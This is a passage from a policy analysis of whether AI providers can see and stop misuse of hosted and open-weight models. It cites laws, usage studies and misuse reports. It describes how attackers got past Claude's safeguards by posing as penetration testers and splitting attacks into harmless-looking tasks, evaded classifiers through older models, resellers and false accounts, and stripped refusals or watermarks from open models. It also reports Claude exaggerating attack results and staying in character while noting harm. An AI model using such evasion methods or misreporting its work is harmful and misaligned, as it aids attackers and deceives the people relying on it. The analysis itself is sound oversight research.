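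SB 53, signed in September 2025, adopted incident reporting. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer's internal use of the model was involved, but it doesn't have to include prompts or user identities. Qualifying events are severe, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers would probably hear of many of these from the news or the police.

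SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so the law does not punish a developer for failing to notice one it had no means of seeing. Large developers must still publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to such incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it or to report. An open-weight developer can write a framework that relies on public sources and outside reports, but if it promised to monitor users and then published the weights, it would break that commitment.

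New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, and the report must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act requires developers to report what they know, but it does not require them to have access to users' conversations in order to release a model.

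### Acceptable use policies and licences

A provider can also take on duties by contract, usually through an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Hosted providers put these policies in their terms of service, while open developers often put them in the licence.

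These policies bind the user and give the developer a right to act against a breach, but normally do not oblige it to look for one. Meta's Llama licences also require the licensee to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use of the model. Klyman sees such policies as a way to move responsibility from the developer to the user. He also found that neither the EU AI Act nor the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the Biden administration required firms to enforce their own policies.

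The 12 developers in his sample that published their main model's weights prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for the 18 that did not. One possible explanation he offers is that prohibitions have fewer drawbacks for a developer that often cannot enforce them against individual users. The comparison may also be skewed because the sample excluded the many open developers that had no policy.

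Detecting breaches is only one obstacle to enforcing a licence of this kind, and complete logs of users' conversations would not remove the others. The licence rests on copyright, but courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, because it requires a human author and a machine-run process produces the weights. People who receive a model through an intermediary may have no contract with the developer. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure that users have seen them.

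Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined how often open developers set such rules. They read the model cards, the pages that describe a model and its limits, for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Almost all the models had a card, and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not have better documentation.

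The study left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because their cards and licences do not mention the usage policy on the company's website. Including them would roughly double the share to 40%. Leaving them out makes sense if the question is whether a policy binds anyone, because a person who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists.

Of the models, 61.4% came with permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences give everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the material, so a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with them, and Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. For most popular open-weight models, the developer has therefore set no clear contractual limit on use, and would find few breaches of contract even if it could see every use.

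Policies still have some effect. Klyman expects companies to comply because they fear legal trouble, and most individuals have no interest in producing forbidden content. But the people who ignore the terms matter most for the visibility argument. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. Hosted providers have enforcement problems too, since users can often phrase requests to get past the safeguards.

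### Whose duty requires seeing use

Some laws require whoever runs a service to see and act on what its users do. The clearest example is China's 2023 rules for generative AI services. According to Klyman, they require service providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the rules cover both open and closed models. A Chinese company that publishes a model and also offers it as a chatbot must therefore police use of the chatbot. Another company that downloads the model and runs a public service with it must do the same for its own service.

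The EU AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Deployers of these systems will have to monitor how they work and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet because the EU amendments of July 2026 postponed them. When they start, they will apply to an employer whether it runs an open-weight model on its own server or uses a hosted service, and the employer will hold the records.

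Klyman notes that cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models often have use restrictions in their contracts with those developers, but he found little evidence that they filter requests to enforce each developer's policy. The policies also differ a lot. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the categories he compared. A developer that wanted hosting companies to monitor for misuse would have to negotiate for it, and could do so only with companies that needed its permission to host its models.

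When a private person runs a model at home, these laws require the developer of the weights to try to learn about serious harm, but they don't require anyone to see what that person types. A lawmaker who finds this unacceptable can try to change the law, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did. Under the rules now in force in the EU, and those in California and New York, a developer that publishes weights does not break the law just because it can no longer see how people use them. Premise 1 therefore has to rest on the harm a provider could prevent if it did see how people use its models.

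## Checking what providers of hosted models learn and do

How much a company loses by publishing its weights depends on premise 2, that providers of hosted models learn how people use them and act on what they learn. Providers publish studies of how people generally use a model, and separate reports on users they caught breaking the rules.

### Usage studies

People send Claude millions of messages a day, too many for Anthropic's staff to read, and many contain personal or business secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to analyse these messages.

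Suppose a student asks Claude to check a chemistry calculation. A model reads the conversation and writes a short summary of the task, such as "check a titration problem", under instructions to leave out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. It then discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. A model names and describes each remaining group, and a further check removes any group whose description reveals private information. An analyst sees the names and sizes of the groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, without reading the conversations.

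Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It identified the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups shown to the analyst contained private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can do it often. But the accuracy test measured only how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds users who disguise what they are doing.

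Clio's first large study covered one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude's own app. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education 6% to 10% each. The study left out business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the programming interface, so it would have missed the tutoring firm's students.

OpenAI published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with academic economists in September 2025. OpenAI put the sample at 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer accounts, and classified them with software so that staff did not read the messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

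A provider learns a lot about its ordinary customers from studies like these, but very little about the rare dangerous ones, whom the visibility argument is about. If thirty people in a million asked for help with a nerve agent, Clio could discard them as too small a group, under a rule that protects users' privacy.

Clio is more useful against misuse that involves many accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts together formed a recognisable pattern that no single conversation revealed, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also uses Clio to find topics on which its other safeguards raise too many or too few alarms.

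### Reports of misuse

Providers find individual offenders using classifiers that check each request and investigators who follow up on what the classifiers flag. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had found in these two ways and banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI counts networks instead, and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024. Neither number measures how many people were involved, since one attacker may hold hundreds of accounts and one account may serve many people.

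The case reports show more about how providers notice misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August, describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also describes a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, romance fraud and misuse involving biology. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the 2026 report cannot show how common misuse is.

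One of the five biology cases behind the October 2026 news coverage of Claude and biological weapons began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Because the application mentioned a military research institute, Anthropic's staff investigated. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. A filter alone would have blocked the request without exposing the platform.

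In the same month, Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older and weaker models with fewer safeguards, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis. In a third case, a user drafted a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

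The last two cases involved toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons, and the classifiers let most of the work through by design. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Its staff could read what the researchers were doing but could not tell from the text whether they meant harm.

Anthropic concludes from the cases that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to verified users. It does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. It also argues that providers learn things about research in other countries that governments don't know. That is a benefit of hosting, but it depends on researchers choosing to disclose their work to an American company.

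### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The fullest account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

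Claude's training should have led it to refuse to help. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work, and no instance had the wider context.

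An attack began when a person entered a target. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and produced a report. A person read the report and decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's example, this stage took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The attackers approved the main steps, including what to take.

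Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times it carried out several operations per second, which no human team could match. But it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off its safeguards. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations when it thought this was appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

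The case is good evidence for premise 2. Anthropic found a pattern that no single request revealed, and it could warn victims who might not have known that anyone had broken in. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have noticed nothing. The victims would have had to rely on their own security teams or on other companies whose services the attackers used.

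However, the attackers had already stolen data by the time Anthropic intervened, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams, which banning a Claude account could not undo. Anthropic concedes that false identities kept the group hidden long enough to launch the campaign. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. It also does not name the victims or publish technical traces that other security firms could check, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic's 2026 report does include such traces for several operations.

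Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude. The group relied mainly on standard open-source hacking tools and could have connected them to another model after the ban, but whether it did so is unknown.

### Accounts that hide their users

A provider that bans an account may not know who was using it. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application sent traffic through American servers to hide where its users were, and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they wrote. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users continued to reach Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. The operator also redirected biology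 questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse.

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule of June 2026 closes part of this gap but does not help when someone chooses a weaker model, as the bird flu researcher did.

Some misuse comes through real customers' accounts. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The service's records would have identified that company as the user. Resellers also make it hard to tell who is using a model. The account used for the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

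The largest numbers come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), which accused three competing Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says the companies used commercial proxy services that created false accounts in bulk and spread the traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other firms' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

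Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details attached to requests, and information about the infrastructure they used. Other firms had sometimes seen the same activity on their services. In September 2026, Anthropic added more companies and reported much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
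|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of running a proxy service through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

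Anthropic also claims that over ten days Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. If so, Anthropic was reading the messages of people who had never chosen to use its service. One of them, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person.

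The companies have said little publicly. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies accused by then had responded publicly. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted a Chinese expert who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. The expert had formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

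The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations on September 8 against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. None of the four immediately responded to a request for comment, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation is common worldwide, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Even if distillation is common, the companies could still have used false accounts, as alleged. Z.AI's position is awkward because it co-wrote the framework in which Tse and colleagues call unmonitored misuse a major concern about open-weight models.

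Outsiders cannot check the numbers, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the attacks to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But its claims have some support from the agencies' advisory and from OpenAI, which, Just Security reports, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

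Even if Anthropic's figures are all accurate, they reflect poorly on its monitoring. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic told two senators on June 10 that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic's count for May to July was over 151 million. If both counts were complete, more than 120 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, mostly when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. If the later count includes earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet traced to Alibaba, Anthropic had missed much of the campaign when it wrote to the senators.

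Some detection came in time to be useful. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation before the company released the model it was training, and saw it redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of launch. But most requests used for distillation are harmless, so these cases mainly show how hard it is to know who holds an account. They are weaker evidence about a person who asks for help with a weapon, since a classifier may block that request whoever sends it, though in general determined users can evade monitoring.

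### Warnings that did not prevent harm

A provider can also identify a dangerous user and still fail to prevent an attack. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed afterwards that it had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content connected with violence, and had banned it. The company considered alerting the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its standard at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

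Nobody can know whether a warning in June 2025 would have prevented the killings eight months later. The ban did not prevent them, and OpenAI had information that a developer of open weights would have lacked. The case therefore supports the claim that hosted providers see warning signs, but weakens the claim that they use them well. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, it would also report more people who had no intention of hurting anyone, which would intrude on their privacy.

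Anthropic's report on fake dating apps describes a different failure. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. Human workers handled video calls, which made the apps more convincing, and users paid to keep talking.

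The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. The false advertising and the payments took place outside the conversations, so reading any single exchange would not have revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google. By then, thousands of people had talked to personas they believed were real.

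### What is known about detection rates

None of the providers' reports described here gives the share of misuse that the provider detects. To calculate it, a provider would need to know the total, including the cases it missed. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned could belong to most of the people who used Claude for cyberattacks that year or to a small fraction of them. Providers also choose which cases to publish and have reason to present successes, though Anthropic did disclose that the operator of the biology platform returned within days of its ban.

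An outside body could estimate a provider's detection rate. With the provider's permission, testers could open ordinary accounts, carry out a planned set of prohibited tasks without warning the monitoring staff, and count how many accounts the provider flagged. The outside body could also use police records. If investigators found 50 criminals who had used a hosted model and the provider had already banned 10 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 20%. This estimate would be rough, because criminals whom the police catch may also be easier for the provider to notice. No independent estimate of either kind appears to exist.

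How well providers detect misuse probably depends a lot on its type. Providers have a good chance of noticing a request on a topic that their classifiers cover, such as making a known pathogen more dangerous, even if a user sends it only once. They can also notice large or unusually fast operations, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Someone who asks a few ambiguous questions through a reseller, or uses an older model, is much harder to find.

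AI Frontiers, which opposes restrictions, accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce several kinds of risk by filtering requests and controlling access to their weights, and that they can monitor for malicious use and suspend unauthorised users. The evidence supports premise 2 for some serious misuse, but a government cannot assume that hosted providers detect most of it.

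## Checking what can be learned about the use of open models

According to premise 3, a provider that releases a model's weights no longer knows how people use the model. The provider does lose the logs for any copy that somebody else runs, but public sites still count downloads, hosting companies handle prompts, and security researchers find running copies and criminals' tools. They collect this information for their own reasons, and few have a duty to share it with the provider.

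### Downloads

Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, counts downloads of each one. Its summer 2026 report, published on August 14, put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at 2,045 million so far that year, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Fortune (2026) gave the report's figures for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. If that figure includes other sites, Hugging Face's count misses about a third of the total.

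Neither number is a count of people. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face records requests for certain model files, so one user or automated process can produce many downloads. If the chemistry tutoring firm tests its app every night on a fresh machine that downloads the model again, it adds 365 downloads a year. Someone who downloads the same model to a laptop once to write fraudulent emails adds one, and a friend who gets the files from him on a memory stick adds none.

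The totals also mostly count downloads of small models. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of the report, says that among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A government worried about pandemics would learn little from these totals, because most of the downloads are of models far too weak to help start one. It could still look up the download count of a single large model.

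Hugging Face can see more about each model than it publishes. For example, requests made through its software library carry a label naming the coding agent that sent them, such as Claude Code or Codex. Hugging Face publishes each agent's monthly share of this traffic, and in June 2026 more than a third of it was labeled "unknown". The label identifies the tool that fetched a file but doesn't show what the file was for.

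### Modified versions

People who adapt an open-weight model often publish the result. These derivatives include models trained further on new data, compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, and combinations of several models. Most of Qwen's derivatives are adapters, small files that adjust the original model without replacing it.

Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama had. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

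A derivative model reveals more about use than a download does, because its name and description often indicate its purpose. If a hospital publishes a version of Qwen trained to summarise patient notes in Portuguese, Alibaba learns about a use that it may never have considered. Researchers, competitors and the rest of the public can learn about it too, whereas normally only the provider of a hosted model can see what customers have trained it to do.

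Developers added roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need at least 30 hours to check one day's additions. But 1.5% of the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face at the end of July attracted 99.2% of downloads, according to Wallstreetcn. Reviewing those roughly 44,000 models would therefore cover nearly all the downloads on the site.

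That would be a sensible way to look for widespread problems, such as a popular version with a hidden flaw. It would work badly against a small group of criminals, because the 85.6% of models with fewer than 200 downloads are easy to overlook, and a privately shared model would not appear on the site at all.

Tracing a derivative to its origin can also be difficult. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models. Someone may adapt Unsloth's version of Qwen without visiting Alibaba's page. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions, so the next user may not know they existed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that chains of derivatives often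 cross national borders, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for a harm.

### Models altered for abuse

Public sites also list versions of models that people have made for harmful purposes or that are well suited to them. Casper and colleagues report that developers have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone can find many of these by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals. The number is good evidence that removing safeguards is common, but weaker evidence of harm, since novelists and security researchers also want models that refuse less.

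Some versions of open models leave less doubt about how they are used. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models trained specifically for malicious tasks. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. One of their sources is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. Outsiders can therefore find out which kind of tool offenders prefer without any provider's logs.

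Deepfake models can reveal even more. If someone publishes an adapter that makes an image generator produce sexual pictures of a particular actress, its page shows the purpose and the victim. She can complain, the site can remove the adapter, and the police can ask who uploaded it. The page does not show how many pictures people made with the adapter, who made them, or where they sent them.

Studies of published derivatives cover only the models people choose to publish. Someone who trains a model on photographs of a former partner has no reason to put it on a public site. This kind of abuse may be more common than abuse involving published models, but nobody knows how many private models exist.

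### Hosting and routing companies

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can keep logs, run classifiers and close accounts, but the model's developer learns nothing from this unless the company shares what it finds.

Some companies publish totals of model use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps to many different models, counts the tokens, or pieces of words, that each model reads and writes. This measures use more directly than downloads do. In OpenRouter's data, Chinese models took a large lead in the summer of 2025 and extended it by the end of the year. DeepSeek's models processed the most tokens, even though Qwen leads by far on downloads. The two rankings probably differ because people tend to run small models themselves and pay someone else to run large ones.

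OpenRouter's figures leave out models run on private machines and customers who buy directly from a hosting company. They also don't distinguish a fraudulent letter from an honest one of the same length. Learning what people use models for requires classifying the text of their requests. Companies such as Moonshot, which publish weights and also sell access to the same models, can do this on their own service. Moonshot could find that many of its customers write code, and assume that people who run Kimi on their own machines do much the same. That assumption is least safe for people who chose a private machine to keep others from seeing what they were doing.

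Hosting companies matter most for learning how the strongest models are used. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. An individual who wants to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will usually have to go through a hosting company, which can see the requests. A skilled team can instead rent machines from a cloud company and install the model itself. The cloud company then knows who is paying, but would not normally read what passes through the customer's software.

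For now, these records are therefore best for the models that cause most concern. But hardware is getting cheaper, and developers keep making smaller models more capable. In a few years, a desktop computer may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a rented server today, and no company would see the requests.

### Scanning for exposed installations

People who run a model at home often use Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet, and many people do this without adding a password.

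SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, searched for these installations together. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different machines in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*). A little over 30% of the machines were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

The researchers saw 36% of the machines only once. About 23,000 machines, 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The number of models that people could reach on a typical day was therefore much smaller than the headline figure.

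The scans showed in detail what people had installed. Llama models were the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, however the researchers weighted the data. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which an ordinary computer with a good graphics card can run. More than 48% of the machines offered models that could call tools, for example to run code or connect to other software. A developer can learn from this that people are connecting its model to other systems, and test the next version accordingly.

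The researchers also found at least 201 machines, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. They could see only instructions that the machines disclosed on request. A model retrained to comply with every request needs no such instructions, so their method would have missed it. They also couldn't tell from a machine's configuration what anyone had asked the model. A bored student may have set up a machine with an "uncensored" instruction, and someone may be using one with default settings to write phishing emails.

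A more serious problem is that the scan could find only installations that their owners had exposed to the internet, usually through carelessness. It misses anyone who installs Ollama and keeps the default setting. A person planning an attack has every reason to keep it, so the scan is worst at covering the people who matter most to the visibility argument. Nobody knows how many private installations exist, so it is also impossible to calculate what share of the total the 175,108 machines represent.

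Even when researchers find a machine, they may not find its owner. Depending on the method, they could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines. SentinelLABS also warns that attackers can send requests to an exposed machine while its owner pays for the electricity. A log on that machine would then record the attacker's prompts, but the machine's internet address would lead the police to the owner's home.

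### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

Two malicious programs from 2025 show that how much can be learned about the use of an open-weight model depends on where it runs. While running, both programs prompted a model to write commands or code for them.

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, discovered the first, called LAMEHUG, in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers emailed government officials with the malware in an attached archive. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, says the emails appeared to come from representatives of ministries. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes LAMEHUG to APT28, a group widely linked to Russian military intelligence.

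Once an official opened the file, LAMEHUG sent a request to Hugging Face, which ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to answer it. The request was for one-line Windows commands that would gather information about the computer and collect documents from particular folders. LAMEHUG ran the returned commands and sent the results to the attackers.

Alibaba could not see any of this, but Hugging Face could, at least in principle. Cato Networks found that the attackers used about 270 access tokens, the codes that identify an account to Hugging Face's service. Because the infected computers sent the requests themselves, the service's records could also have included their internet addresses. Hugging Face could have used the tokens to block the accounts and the addresses to help warn the victims.

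No public evidence shows that it used its records in this way. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* covers several cases in which malware called AI services, and says only that the requests "likely generated an audit log" that the services could investigate. The tokens might not have identified the attackers either, since people can open accounts under false names or steal tokens, as they did with Claude.

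The other program, PromptLock, was a research prototype of ransomware. It ran gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, locally through Ollama, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Requests to a local model don't pass through any company's service, so presumably no company had a record of them. The investigators who police OpenAI's hosted service could not have seen PromptLock in use.

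| Who might learn of the use | LAMEHUG | PromptLock |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Alibaba: nothing directly | OpenAI: nothing directly |
| The company running the model | Hugging Face: requests, account tokens, probably the infected computers' addresses | No such company |
| Anyone who obtains a copy of the malware | The instructions to the model, its name and the tokens | The instructions to the model and its name |

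Programs of the kind in the last row usually contain the text they send to the model, so an investigator who has the program can read the prompts without any logs. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a systematic search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for checking. The researchers looked for prompts written into the code and for the distinctive patterns of AI companies' access keys. They found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys, though many of the files were not malicious. Among the malicious ones was MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model.

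An access key is a useful clue because the company that issued it can look up the account. Malware that runs a local model doesn't need a key, so investigators can search only for its prompts. They also need somebody to catch the program and submit it.

Wiz points out that the attackers it studied gained little by calling a model during the attack. They could have asked a model for the code beforehand, tested it, and put it in the malware. The AI services would then have received no requests from infected computers, and the code would probably have worked better, since the models sometimes refused or produced commands that failed. An attacker who did this with a model on his own machine would leave behind ordinary malware, and investigators might never learn that AI had been involved, let alone which model. We therefore know about cases like LAMEHUG partly because the attackers called a model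 during the attack when they didn't need to. Cato Networks thinks they were only trying out the technique.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can try to make an open-weight model's text traceable by adding a watermark. Where several words would do equally well, the software favours some of them in a pattern set by a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can test a long enough passage and estimate whether the model wrote it.

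The provider of a hosted service controls the software that chooses the words, but a person who downloads the weights can use other software. Researchers have therefore tried to train the pattern into the weights themselves, but Tse and colleagues say that users can remove it by retraining the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates text.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. One method is to train the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase. If a company then sells access to a suspiciously similar model, the developer can send the phrase and check for that answer. Other methods compare weights to identify the original model a derivative came from, or place a mark in the weights that is meant to survive modification. Some researchers have proposed mapping all the models on public sites, so that anyone can look up which models a derivative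 is related to. Tse and colleagues write that both the comparison and the marking methods "can be defeated with some effort", but that they make anonymous misuse harder.

For the visibility argument, the main weakness of these techniques is that they identify the model but not its user. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same files with the same mark. If the police traced a watermark in a set of threatening letters to a Qwen model, the suspects would still include everyone with a copy. By contrast, a hosted provider that recognises its model's output may be able to search its logs for the account that requested it.

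Watermarks are more useful for research on large numbers of texts or images. A clever fraudster will remove the watermark, but many people won't bother. If enough watermarks survive, researchers can estimate how much of the material on a social network came from a particular model, and whether the amount is growing. Tse and colleagues say these methods are already useful in practice.

### The gap that open developers concede

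Z.AI publishes open weights, so it has a commercial interest in playing down the loss of visibility into how such models are used. Yet its framework with Concordia AI lists this loss first among misuse risks, partly because untraceable harm is harder to remedy. Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open-weight models "methodologically underdeveloped" and note that developers, including Meta, acknowledge the gap.

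The proxy signals they recommend watching are abuse of comparable hosted models, derivatives on public sites, and shared incident warnings. These "do not close the visibility gap", but they can reveal kinds of misuse, which may help a developer decide what to filter out of the training data for its next model. For example, after Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign of September 2025, any open developer could test whether its own model would help attackers who split their work into harmless-looking pieces. This kind of learning requires hosted providers to keep monitoring their users and publishing what they find. If every strong model were open and ran on private machines, open developers would have much less to learn from.

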